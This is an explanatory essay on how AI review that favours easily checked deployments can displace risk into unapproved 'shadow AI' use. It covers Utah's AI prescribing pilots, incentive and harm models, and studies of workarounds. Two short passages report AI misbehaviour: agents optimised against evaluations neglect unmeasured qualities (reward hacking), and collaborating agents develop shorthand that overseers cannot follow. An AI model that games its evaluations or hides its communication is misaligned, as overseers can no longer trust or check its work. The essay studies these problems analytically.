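# How AI oversight that rewards easily checked deployments can move risk out of sight

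## What the claim says and how AI deployments are reviewed

Organisations and governments increasingly check AI systems before people rely on them. A hospital committee may have to sign off a diagnostic tool, a regulator may ask the tool's maker for clinical evidence, and a company that builds large AI models may test a new one for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Review here means any process that must approve, assess or audit an AI deployment, whether an employer or a law requires it. Reviewers most readily approve uses they can judge from documents and tests, so people whose uses are harder to judge have a reason to pursue them outside review. Risk may then move out of sight, and the record of approved systems makes the remaining risk look smaller than it is.

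Medicine has both AI that is closely reviewed and AI that is not reviewed at all. On 5 October 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The app analyses photographs of the patient's face, asks about medical history and scores the severity of the acne, and severe or complex cases go to a doctor (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026). Under the state's conditions, listed in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may prescribe only low-risk topical drugs, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and may not prescribe to minors or pregnant patients.

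At first, two Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription before a pharmacy receives it. If the system agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time and never misses a condition that should have stopped it, the company can apply to have them check prescriptions after the fact instead. In the last stage, they audit a monthly sample of at least 10%. News accounts of the timetable differ slightly. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports 100 patients in the first stage and about 500 more in the second, while Sunil reports that the second stage covers the first 500 prescriptions.

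Doctors elsewhere ask ChatGPT clinical questions through personal accounts, without regulatory assessment or their employer's approval, as Petersson, Irgang and colleagues found in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (2026).

The contrast illustrates the claim but does not prove it. The Swedish physicians answered their survey between December 2023 and January 2024, months before Utah's legislature created the office that supervises the pilot, so they cannot have turned to chatbots because of Utah's rules. Review also does not settle whether a use is safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract behind the Nolla pilot, expressly says that the state does not endorse or approve the company's use of AI. When Utah let an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, 11 of the 14 members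 of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, which the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges.

### Legible and illegible deployments

A legible deployment is one whose safety a reviewer can assess easily, whether through documents, through tests or because its scope is narrow. The acne pilot is legible in all these respects. It treats one condition from a fixed list of drugs, and physicians can compare its decisions with their own. An illegible deployment is one that a reviewer cannot see or cannot easily assess. A general chatbot on a doctor's phone is illegible for both reasons, because the hospital does not know about it and could not list the questions it might have to answer. An illegible deployment is not necessarily dangerous, since the doctor may only be using the chatbot to shorten a letter. A legible system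 can still harm people if its tests do not cover the way it fails.

The term "legible" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments made populations, land and forests legible, meaning that an official with no local knowledge could identify, count and tax them. Legibility therefore depends on who is looking. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, Scott describes a Connecticut road that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Both names serve the locals well, but an ambulance dispatcher needs "Route 77".

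Scott's example of the French door-and-window tax most closely resembles the problem with review. The tax dates from the Directory, which governed France in the late 1790s. Its designer presumably reasoned that the number of openings in a house was proportional to its size, so an assessor could count them from outside without measuring anything or going in. Peasants then built and altered houses to have as few openings as possible. The treasury could recover its losses by raising the rate per opening, but by Scott's account the effects on the rural population's health lasted more than a century. The assessment was easy because it relied on one visible feature, and people changed that feature at the expense of their health, which the assessor did not record.

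Scott also found that some peasants under Russian land reforms changed only the paperwork. They registered their scattered strips as consolidated farms but kept farming the strips as before. Scott writes of a "shadow land-tenure system" that always exists beneath the official one.

Legibility is still worth wanting. In a reply that Cato Unbound published with the essay, the economist Brad DeLong argued that a state cannot protect people from local disorder if it cannot see them. Similarly, oversight cannot protect patients whose doctor uses an AI tool that nobody else knows about.

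With AI, illegibility can also arise without anyone trying to hide. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues pointed out that AI agents working together may develop shorthand and conventions that make them more efficient but harder for people to follow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes up this tension and warns that companies deploying such systems may be unable to meet basic compliance duties even if they want to.

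### What reviewers look at

Several kinds of review rely mainly on written descriptions. A company approval committee typically reads a form stating what the tool is for, what data it will receive and who supplies it, perhaps with a security questionnaire and a demonstration. For an impact assessment, the organisation predicts whom a system could harm and how it will prevent that harm, and the reviewer judges whether the reasoning is complete and the safeguards plausible. A register gives even less detail, listing the AI systems in use, usually with an owner, a purpose and a risk category, and its readers see only what somebody entered. Manual registration tends to lag behind actual use because a developer can connect a product to a new AI model with a single request. *AI Trust OS* (2026) raises this problem in proposing continuous automated monitoring.

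Product conformity assessment examines the evidence more closely, checking before sale or use that a product meets legal requirements for a stated purpose. European Union law treats software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, so its maker must produce technical documentation and clinical evidence. In the United States, such tools generally need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration before companies can market them for clinical use, as Rader and Brownstein explain in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (2026). In both systems, assessors examine a product for the use its maker describes, so a general chatbot whose maker describes no medical use may never be assessed, no matter what doctors ask it.

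Bias audits and pre-release model tests rely on measurement. An auditor checking a hiring tool for bias compares how often it selects applicants from different groups, using data from the employer or the vendor. The result covers those groups and that data, and the auditor may learn little about how recruiters use the scores. Before a large model is released, testers give it tasks such as finding security flaws or answering questions about pathogens, and record what it can do and what it refuses to do. They learn how the model behaves under test conditions, but they cannot examine every product that other companies will build on it.

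In the scheme that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out, regulators reviewing a system in use ask whether its failures exceed the allowed level of risk, point to a breach of the approved use or undermine the certification. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes current oversight as mainly retrospective and dependent on information from the regulated party, and warns of a real danger that it becomes a formality. Utah relies on company reports but is trying to reduce that dependence. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KSL that Nolla's monthly reports contain "things like the number of patients that they've served". The office says that it verifies the key figures, and that outside auditors examine decision logs stripped of patients' identities.

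### The steps of the claim

The claim that review can push risk out of sight has four steps:

1. Review costs more for uses that are hard to assess.
2. Some of those uses leave review, or never enter it, because of that cost.
3. Outside review they are less safe, or harm from them is harder to notice.
4. Total risk therefore falls by less than the records of reviewed systems suggest, or even rises.

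Utah gives direct evidence that AI deployments take more work to approve when they are harder to check. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that it authorised prescription renewals before other clinical uses because "the task is narrow and the safety question is easy to state plainly". Doctronic's pilot could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but under the revised terms each group of medications needs 250 of its own. A company with four groups would now need 1,000 prescriptions, rather than 250, to move all of them. The change is sensible, because a good record on one drug is weak evidence about another, but it means a varied service takes more work to approve than a uniform one.

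Utah also turns uses away for reasons other than difficulty. The office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Emergency care and controlled substances have stayed outside the pilots so far. Review has prevented a risk if a company then drops its plan for an AI that prescribes opioids, or if a company narrows its plan until reviewers can assess it. Risk moves only when someone goes ahead with less review or none.

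The general argument is weakest on how often people carry on using AI without approval. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which surveys writing on unapproved AI in critical infrastructure, finds several works arguing that restrictive rules encourage informal use and make risk worse. Rader and Brownstein likewise describe physicians who quietly bypass slow hospital governance. Both accounts of motive are plausible, but neither measures how many people would have used an approved tool if the process had been quicker.

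In the acne pilot, a severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to checking every prescription. A doctor who acts on a chatbot's poor advice may not realise that the chatbot caused the harm, and no procedure requires anyone to find out. Harm from unreviewed chatbot use is therefore harder to notice, even if it is no more frequent. However, some unreviewed uses carry hardly any risk, and a careful doctor may check a chatbot's answer more thoroughly than a hurried one checks the output of an approved device.

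The conclusion has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that review reduces risk by less than its records suggest, though it may still be well worth having. The strong form is that total risk rises, which also depends on how much activity moves out of review and how much more dangerous it becomes. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a mathematical model of staff who bring their own AI tools to work, in which an outright ban leaves risk almost unchanged. This supports a severe version of the weak form, since the ban achieves little but doesn't make matters worse. The result is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how staff respond.

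### Displaced and uncovered risk

Risk is displaced if it is outside review because review exists, and would otherwise have been elsewhere or smaller. Risk that would have been there anyway is uncovered. Companies' use of unreleased AI models is probably a case of uncovered risk. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal duties apply mainly when a developer releases a system to outsiders, so much of what happens before release was never under review.

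Suppose two hospitals each set up an AI approval committee, and a year later each has 100 uses of AI among its staff, 40 of them on personal accounts unknown to the committee. In the first hospital, the same 40 were on personal accounts before the committee existed. In the second, all 100 had run on a tool the hospital supplied and could monitor, and 40 moved to personal accounts when the committee began asking for paperwork. The displacement share, the fraction of uses that move to an unreviewed route when review begins or tightens, is zero in the first hospital and 40% in the second, although a survey at the end of the year would give the same result in both.

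Risk can also grow without any use changing its route. A doctor in the first hospital who used to discuss a chatbot's answers with colleagues may keep using it but stop discussing it once the committee forbids its use. The displacement share stays at zero, but the risk from this secrecy is still displaced risk, because it would have been smaller without the committee.

Separating the two kinds of risk requires a comparison with what would have happened without review. Counting unapproved uses before and after review began is a poor substitute while AI use is growing fast. More than 80% of the physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. A hospital that set up a review committee in 2023 could well have found more unapproved use in 2026 even if the committee had caused none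 of it. A better comparison would follow similar hospitals that introduced review at different times, or not at all.

Surveys can at least show where displacement is unlikely to explain AI use. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports that a quarter of 1,005 British family doctors used such tools in January 2025, and that only 3% of those users said their employer had prohibited it. Bans can therefore explain little of this use, although the lack of an approved alternative might explain more.

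The two cases need different remedies. Quicker or cheaper review may bring displaced uses back under review, but it doesn't help with a use that no rule covers. For that, someone has to extend review or find another safeguard.

Risk can end up outside effective review when staff use tools without approval or when AI developers use unreleased models internally. It can also happen when organisations define or classify a system as out of scope, complete the paperwork without reducing the danger, or behave well only under inspection, and when activity shifts to the unwatched part of a field.

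## Why rewarding what can be checked can move risk

Review affects how people divide their effort between work that reviewers check and work that they don't, and whether people go through review at all. Economists have studied both decisions for decades, mainly in connection with pay, crime and banking. Three small models contain most of the reasoning, one for effort, one for whether people go through review and one for total harm. The worked examples use invented numbers, so they show how the quantities relate but not how large any of them is in practice.

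### How checked work crowds out unchecked work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if teachers care about their pupils and the tests measure basic skills accurately. When two parts of a job compete for a worker's attention and the employer can measure only one, rewarding that part can draw attention away from the other.

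A team developing an AI tool for hospital triage faces a similar choice. It can put effort into the documents and tests that an approval committee will check, or into watching how nurses use the tool on the ward, which the committee never sees. In a simplified version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, *x* is the checked effort and *y* the unchecked effort. Each unit of checked effort brings the team a reward *a*, such as faster approval. Nobody rewards the unchecked effort, but the team cares about patients, and this motive is worth *m* per unit. The effort costs the team

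½(x² + y²) + gxy

The first part makes each extra unit of effort harder than the last. The second part describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. If *g* is positive, doing more of one makes the other harder, for instance because the same few people do both.

The team chooses *x* and *y* to make ax + my, minus this cost, as large as possible. It stops adding effort of either kind when one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, so a = x + gy and m = y + gx. Solving the two equations gives

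x = (a − gm) / (1 − g²)

y = (m − ga) / (1 − g²)

When *g* lies between 0 and 1, a higher reward *a* therefore raises checked effort and lowers unchecked effort. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and *m* is 1. With a reward of 1, the team puts 0.67 units of effort into each kind of work. If the reward rises to 1.5, checked effort doubles to 1.33 and unchecked effort halves to 0.33. At a reward of 2, the team stops watching the ward. The team's total effort rises with each increase in the reward, but the committee sees only the improvement in the documents and tests.

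Patients may still be safer after the change. If a unit of ward monitoring prevents as much harm as a unit of documentation and testing, the gain of 0.67 in documentation and testing outweighs the loss of 0.33 in monitoring. If monitoring prevents three times as much, the total benefit falls from 2.67 to 2.33. The change breaks even when a unit of unchecked work prevents 1/g times as much harm as a unit of checked work, which is twice as much in this example.

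Holmstrom and Milgrom's main remedy is a weaker reward. For the cost function above, their formula for the best reward becomes

a = (B₁ − gB₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − g²))

B₁ is the value of a little more checked effort, and B₂ is the value of a little more unchecked effort. The top line subtracts the value of the unchecked work that the reward drives out, and it reaches zero at the same break-even point. In the bottom line, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the random error in the measurement. A noisier measurement makes the reward depend more on luck, so the reward should be weaker.

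Sometimes it is best not to reward the easily checked work at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who can easily check whether a contractor finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If every hour spent on finishing on time is an hour not spent on the unmeasured work, and the job is worthless when none of that work is done, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. This relies on the contractor being willing to do some work without a bonus, just as the triage team's monitoring relies on its concern for patients.

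An approval committee can't weaken its rewards as easily as an employer can, because it usually has to either approve a tool or refuse it. In the triage example, lowering the reward from 1.5 back to 1 would also halve the checked work while restoring the unchecked work. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies that might suit a committee better. One is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort from the others. A hospital could have one group prepare the evidence and another monitor the tool in use. Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that some tasks can't be separated, since a worker paid for speed can always save time by being less careful. The other remedy is to restrict activities that compete for the worker's time.

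The result reverses when the two kinds of work help each other, which the model represents with a negative *g*. For example, keeping an error log for the committee may help the team notice new kinds of failure on the ward. With *g* at −0.5 and *m* still 1, raising the reward from 1 to 1.5 increases checked effort from 2 to 2.67 and unchecked effort from 2 to 2.33. A review requirement can therefore help or harm the safety work that reviewers don't see, depending on whether it makes that work easier or takes time away from it.

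The same reasoning applies to AI systems themselves, because developers train them to score well on evaluations. Wang and Huang (2026) proved in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that an AI agent optimised against an evaluation will put too little effort into the qualities of its work that the evaluation doesn't cover. In their model, the agent gives each uncovered quality only a fraction 1 − λ of its true weight, where λ measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The proof assumes a fixed budget of effort, and the loss may be small if λ is close to zero.

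Wang and Huang also proved that coverage shrinks as an agent gains tools, provided that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Each tool can go wrong alone or in combination with another. If every pair matters, there are at least 55 things to check with 10 tools and at least 820 with 40. Evaluators who could check five things per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and at most 24% with 40. A committee that assesses agents in the same way each year may therefore be checking a smaller share of what they do as they gain tools.

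The effort model treats the team's own motivation, *m*, as fixed, although a tiresome approval process might weaken people's concern for patients and a good one might strengthen it. It also assumes that the committee never learns to measure the unchecked work, and that the team stays in review no matter how burdensome it becomes.

### Choosing whether to go through review

A person who wants to use an AI tool can often skip review. Suppose the use brings a benefit *b*, and review costs *c* in forms, waiting and changes to the plan. Anyone who skips it has a chance *p* of being caught and paying a penalty *F*, which might be a fine, a disciplinary measure or the loss of the tool. Going through review leaves b − c, and avoiding it leaves b − pF on average. The user avoids review when

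b − pF > b − c, which is the same as pF < c

If a deployment brings a benefit of 100, review costs 40, and avoiding review carries a 5% chance of being caught and penalized 500, the expected penalty is 25. Avoiding review is then worth 75, while going through it is worth 60. Review becomes the better choice if its cost falls to 20, which raises its value to 80, or if the chance of being caught rises to 10%, which lowers the value of avoidance to 50.

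The benefit appears on both sides and cancels out, so a more valuable use gives its owner no extra reason to choose review, as long as the tool works equally well on either route. In practice it may not. An approved tool that arrives six months late loses six months of benefit, which belongs in *c*. Organisations interviewed for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* said such delays kept informal use going, and some tolerated it in the meantime. One participant said "we'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version". Until then, staff there lose a lot by waiting and face almost no penalty for going ahead.

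Review costs also vary from one use to another, and this variation determines the displacement share. Suppose the costs of reviewing 100 uses range evenly from 0 to 50, and the expected penalty for avoiding review is 25. The 50 uses that cost more than 25 to review leave review, so the displacement share is 50%. Halving every review cost or doubling the chance of being caught would keep all 100 in review. The uses that leave are the most expensive to assess, so illegible deployments are the most likely to leave.

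Raising the penalty can also bring users back to review, but it gives them more reason to hide. In the first example, a penalty above 800 would be enough if nothing else changed. But suppose the user can reduce the chance of being caught from 5% to 2% at a cost of 16, perhaps the trouble of keeping a second laptop and retyping the output. At a penalty of 500, hiding isn't worthwhile, because it costs 26 (16 plus an expected penalty of 10), while avoiding review openly costs 25. If the organisation doubles the penalty to 1,000, avoiding review openly costs 50 and hiding costs 36. Review still costs 40, so the user stays outside review and hides, and the organisation is less likely to find out. The penalty would have to be above 1,200 to make review the better option.

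*On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates* (Friehe and Miceli, 2016) analyses a general version of this choice, in which an offender spends on concealment to minimise the sum of that spending and the expected penalty. If enforcement stays the same, a higher penalty increases concealment but still makes offending more expensive, as in the example, where the cost of avoiding review rises from 25 to 36. Offending can increase only if the authority also reduces enforcement, which may happen when concealment makes searching less productive. If the organisation in the example gave up most of its searches and the chance of catching a hidden user fell to 0.5%, avoiding review by hiding would cost 21. Someone whose review costs 23 would then avoid it, though they would have gone through it under the smaller penalty, when avoiding it cost 25.

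Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, concluded more broadly that either harsher punishment or more enforcement may increase crime if offenders can act to avoid punishment. They found that better legal alternatives reduce both crime and avoidance. Making review less burdensome has the same advantage in the route-choice model, because a user who prefers the approved route has nothing to hide. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, had already shown that the cost of avoidance is a reason not to set fines as high as possible. None of these works is about AI, and an employee with a chatbot may differ from an offender who weighs up a crime. Still, they suggest that severe penalties combined with little capacity to detect breaches may make unapproved AI use harder to find without ending it.

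The route-choice model assumes that users know they are choosing, but some don't. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* describes employees who used approved technology, with data they were allowed to see, in ways nobody had assessed. A penalty has little effect on people who believe they are following the rules. Other users comply because they think they should, even when they would gain by not complying. The model also counts only what the user gains or loses, although a patient or customer may bear most of the harm.

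### When total harm rises

Some uses can leave review while total harm still falls, because review makes the remaining uses safer. The outcome depends on how many leave and how harmful they become. Let *h₀* be the average harm per use without review, *h₁* the harm from a reviewed use and *h₂* the harm from a displaced one. If a share *d* of uses is displaced and a share *q* is abandoned, the average harm per original use becomes

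(1 − d − q)h₁ + dh₂

Abandoned uses cause no harm. Assuming that displaced uses are more harmful than reviewed ones, the total exceeds its original level only if

d > (h₀ − (1 − q)h₁) / (h₂ − h₁)

The numerator is the harm that review would prevent if nobody moved outside it, and the denominator is the extra harm from each use that is displaced instead of reviewed. Suppose a use causes 10 units of harm without review, 4 with review and 16 when displaced, and nobody abandons a use. The break-even displacement share is then 6/12, or 50%. If 20% of uses are abandoned, the break-even share rises to about 57%.

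The totals below compare this case with one in which displaced uses stay as harmful as they were before review. Both cases assume 100 uses, with none abandoned. The total before review is 1,000.

| Displacement share | Harm in reviewed uses | Total harm if displaced uses stay at 10 | Total harm if displaced uses rise to 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 25% | 300 | 550 | 700 |
| 50% | 200 | 700 | 1,000 |
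| 75% | 100 | 850 | 1,300 |

As more uses leave review, less harm occurs in those that remain, so an organisation that looks only at its own records would mistake the worst outcome for the greatest success.

If displaced uses are no more harmful than before, total harm cannot rise, however many uses are displaced. The new average combines *h₁*, *h₂* and the zero harm of abandoned uses, so it cannot exceed *h₀* if none of these does. The stronger claim, that review increases total risk, therefore needs a reason why displaced uses become more dangerous. Secrecy may make them more dangerous, as with the doctor who stops discussing a chatbot's answers with colleagues. A developer who moves work to a personal account may also lose the company's security monitoring.

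Banking offers a parallel. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is owners' money that can absorb losses, while shadow banks lend outside these rules. Plantin's *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation* presents a model in which tightening the requirement may push so much activity into shadow banking that overall risk increases. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's 2014 piece of the same title explains that a bank has to transfer more risk for each dollar it raises in the shadow sector than for each dollar it raises on its own balance sheet. Moving the activity therefore also changes how risky it is.

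In other banking models, the shadow sector grows but the system as a whole becomes safer. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022) reviewed several models of capital rules and concluded that growth in shadow banking may offset the rules' intended effect if it is large enough, which makes the overall impact of recent rules less clear. The disagreement is about the size of the effects, which no one can settle by reasoning alone.

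Displaced activity can also become less harmful. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance on crime prevention, calls displacement "benign" when the displaced crime does less harm than the original, as when robbers turn to petty theft. Similarly, a doctor who can no longer ask an unapproved chatbot for diagnoses may still use it, but only to draft letters. Displacement usually offsets only part of the gain from crime prevention, according to the center's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

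An outright ban is the special case in which no use goes through review. Every use is either abandoned or displaced, so total harm rises only if (1 − q)h₂ exceeds h₀. With the harms of 10 and 16 above, total harm rises if fewer than 37.5% of users give up. If the harm from each hidden use stays at 10, total harm falls in proportion to the number of users who give up.

Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, also found that a ban leaves risk almost unchanged. Their model scores an employer by how many of seven kinds of technical control are active, such as software that blocks uploads of confidential data. A ban alone counts as none of the seven, so the remaining gap in enforceable protection stays at its starting value, about 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bello and Hastings describe the model as directional rather than empirical. It does not estimate how many people would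 stop using personal accounts, so its result is an assumption about what bans do, not evidence that they fail.

The conclusion that harm cannot rise unless the displaced uses are more dangerous also assumes that review never makes the reviewed uses worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes one way it could. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, a specialist adapts it for a particular field, and the two share the revenue. Both can invest in safety. If a regulator sets a safety minimum only for the specialist, the developer can invest less and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

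In one example from Laufer and colleagues, the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.50 without regulation, and a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist lowers it to 0.49. The drop is small, but it occurs even though the product stays under review throughout. They proved that, under their assumptions about costs and with safety as the only attribute, some minimum below the unregulated level lowers safety whenever the two companies share revenue. By contrast, minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist raise safety and leave both companies better off, because each gains from the other's investment and the rule guarantees that investment.

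The harm model leaves out lost benefits and the cost of review. If 20 of 100 uses are abandoned and the other 80 go through review, harm falls from 1,000 to 320 with the figures above. If each abandoned use would have brought a benefit of 50 in the same units, society loses 1,000 in benefits to avoid 680 in harm. Because the model uses averages, it also doesn't distinguish many small errors from a rare disaster, though a reviewer may care much more about the disaster.

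### When the most dangerous uses leave

Averages can also mislead because the uses that leave review may differ from those that stay. Suppose an organisation has 80 routine uses, each causing 5 units of harm, and 20 difficult ones, each causing 30. The routine uses cause 400 units in total and the difficult ones 600, making 1,000. When review begins, it halves the harm from the routine uses to 200, but all the difficult uses move to personal accounts and remain as harmful as before.

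If the organisation knew about all 100 uses at the start, its recorded harm falls from 1,000 to 200, or by 80%. Actual harm falls to 800, or by 20%. A fifth of the uses have moved, but they caused three fifths of the harm. Review has halved the harm from the uses it covers. The rest of the recorded fall is harm from the moved uses, which the organisation no longer records.

If secrecy then makes each hidden use 50% more harmful, the harm from each rises from 30 to 45, and together they cause 900. Total harm rises to 1,100, 10% more than before review began. Total harm would be the same as before review if the harm from each hidden use rose by one third, from 30 to 40.

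To measure the effect of review, one must compare the same uses before and after it. In the first version, the hidden uses cause harm of 30 each, three times the average of 10 for all uses before review, but they were already that dangerous, and total harm still falls. A survey could therefore find that unapproved uses are riskier than approved ones even if review had made nothing more dangerous, because the riskier uses may have been more likely to become hidden.

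The organisation's records show harm of 200 whether actual harm is 800 or 1,100. They would show the same figure if the 20 difficult uses had stopped entirely and actual harm were also 200. To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out what happened to the uses that disappeared from the records.

The example assumes that the uses hardest to review are also the most dangerous. This is plausible when the difficulty and the danger both come from a wide scope or unpredictable behaviour, but it need not be true. If 20 of the routine uses leave instead, and review halves the harm from everything else, recorded harm falls by 55% and actual harm by 45%. The displacement share is still 20%, but the records overstate the reduction in harm only slightly.

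## Staff who use AI without approval

An employee can open a chatbot on a phone in seconds, while approval to use the same chatbot for work may take months. Researchers call software that people use for work without their organisation's approval "shadow IT", and AI tools used this way "shadow AI". They had studied shadow IT for years before chatbots appeared, along with workarounds, which are informal ways to get work done by skipping a required step. That research explains well how rules can lead to behaviour that the people who wrote them never see. It is less certain to apply to AI, because many people would use chatbots at work even if there were no rules about them.

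### How a rule produces a workaround

One of the most detailed accounts comes from a large multinational company that let researchers interview its staff about its security rules. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 of these interviews, which lasted about 50 minutes each. Many employees reported breaches, although the interviewers did not encourage them to.

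A workaround usually begins when a rule blocks or slows a task. Of the 118 employees, 53 said security measures had stopped them doing their main work, and 47 described rules that slowed it down. Slow IT support, another common complaint, led 38 people to make their own arrangements. One employee remembered a new colleague who waited about four months for access to the team's systems and got it when he was about to leave.

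The employee then needs a substitute. The new colleague used other people's logins while he waited, a practice that 13 interviewees mentioned. Someone else had no encrypted memory stick, so they copied a file to an ordinary one and deleted the file afterwards. Both substitutes were already available and took less time than following the rule.

Colleagues often accept the workaround, and some teach it. When the company's filters blocked incoming documents, one employee asked senders to disguise them as another file type, and called this "the first trick that was taught to me". Managers had little reason to object. Kirlappos and colleagues concluded that managers, like their staff, valued productivity more than compliance, and the three managers in the study had received no security training.

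After that, the workaround can become routine without anyone writing it down. Eight employees said nobody had acted on the security problems they reported, and people who expect no response have little reason to report anything. The security department hears few complaints and may conclude that its rules are working. New employees may learn the workaround as the normal way to do the job.

All 118 of these employees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 took active steps to protect it. Kirlappos and colleagues therefore used the term "shadow security" for the safeguards that employees invented when they thought they couldn't follow the official rules. Some of these safeguards were weak. For example, deleting a file from an unencrypted memory stick may give the owner a false sense of security.

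The same steps occurred with passwords, file transfers and access rights, so the pattern does not depend on one badly designed rule. The counts do not show how common workarounds were in the company, because the interviewees were volunteers who had answered an item in the staff newsletter. An employee who never mentioned slow IT support may also still have been affected by it.

### Rules that compete for patience

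Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large commercial organisations why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their answers were mainly about the burden compliance would place on them and what they would gain from it. According to the paper, people comply up to a certain point and less after that, and an organisation can influence where that point lies.

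The route-choice model includes only the effort of a single review. If people will put only limited effort into compliance, the effort that every other rule takes matters as well. Suppose an employee will spend 30 minutes a week on security and approval procedures, and existing rules already take 25. A new AI approval form that takes 10 minutes a week would exceed that limit by 5 minutes. The employee may skip the form, even though they would have accepted it in an organisation with fewer rules.

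Alternatively, the employee may complete the AI form and stop encrypting files. The organisation's AI records would then be complete, but the extra risk would lie in the unencrypted files, where nobody is likely to connect it with the form. Interviews with 17 people can make this idea plausible, but they cannot show how large anyone's budget is or whether people draw on a single budget for all rules.

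Kirlappos and colleagues met an employee who carried two laptops because neither could be used for every task. They warned that carrying both could soon exhaust a person's "compliance budget", the effort they are willing to put into following rules. An employee who reached that point might carry only the laptop with the widest access and use it for everything.

### Barcode scanners in hospitals

Hospitals introduced barcode scanners to stop nurses giving patients the wrong drug. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the software checks both against the prescription. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied these scanners between 2003 and 2006 at a 470-bed hospital in the American Midwest and four hospitals on the East Coast. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed staff,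 attended meetings and examined a month of computer logs from the East Coast hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes.

Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts or belt rings, or wore several on a sleeve, so that they could scan a barcode without going to the patient's bedside. Others carried drugs for several patients at once, or muted the alarms so that patients could sleep.

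Most of the causes were mundane. Some computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms, batteries ran out, and wristbands got soaked or chewed. The logs show that nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of about 308,000 drug administrations. In the largest group of drug overrides, 24,620, nurses recorded that the scan had failed but not why. Another 5,062 involved drugs with a missing or unreadable barcode. In only three did nurses give a reason such as there being no need to scan. Few nurses would admit to impatience, so it was probably more common than the logs suggest, but the researchers also saw the faulty equipment themselves.

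The 10.3% does not measure how often nurses use dangerous workarounds. A nurse who cannot scan a torn label may check the drug by eye and record an override, which the hospital can count and investigate. A nurse who instead scans a barcode stuck to a doorjamb leaves a record of a correct scan, so the hospital cannot see this workaround, although it is probably more dangerous than the override.

Direct observation can reveal what is missing from the logs. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation at four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016, meaning that observers concealed what they were looking for.

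The scanning rule clearly caused this workaround, since a barcode on a doorjamb has no other purpose than to satisfy it, but the rule may not have caused the risk. Nurses could give a drug to the wrong patient before hospitals had scanners, and skipping the scan may only return the patient to that earlier level of danger. Koppel and colleagues found that the danger could also rise above that level, because some nurses trusted the scanner so much that they stopped reading the drug's label or checking the wristband by eye. If those nurses then bypassed the scanner too, the patient lost both checks.

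Koppel and colleagues listed the errors each workaround might cause, but they did not count injured patients or compare the hospitals with others that had no scanners. Their study is therefore much better evidence that safety rules produce workarounds than that the harm from workarounds outweighs the rules' benefits.

### What people use unapproved AI for

Unlike a copied barcode, a chatbot is useful whether or not a rule exists. The Swedish physicians surveyed by Petersson and colleagues used AI for clinical decisions, administration and keeping up with research, and some were curious about it. Several asked ChatGPT for a second opinion when they were unsure of a diagnosis or suspected a rare condition. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, without identifying details, and got a list of possible diagnoses. Another used it to turn complicated radiology reports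 into letters that patients could understand.

The researchers asked physicians open questions, such as how AI had changed their work and what had influenced their decision to use it. They had not set out to study unapproved tools, but physicians described them in their answers, so the researchers restarted their analysis with this in mind.

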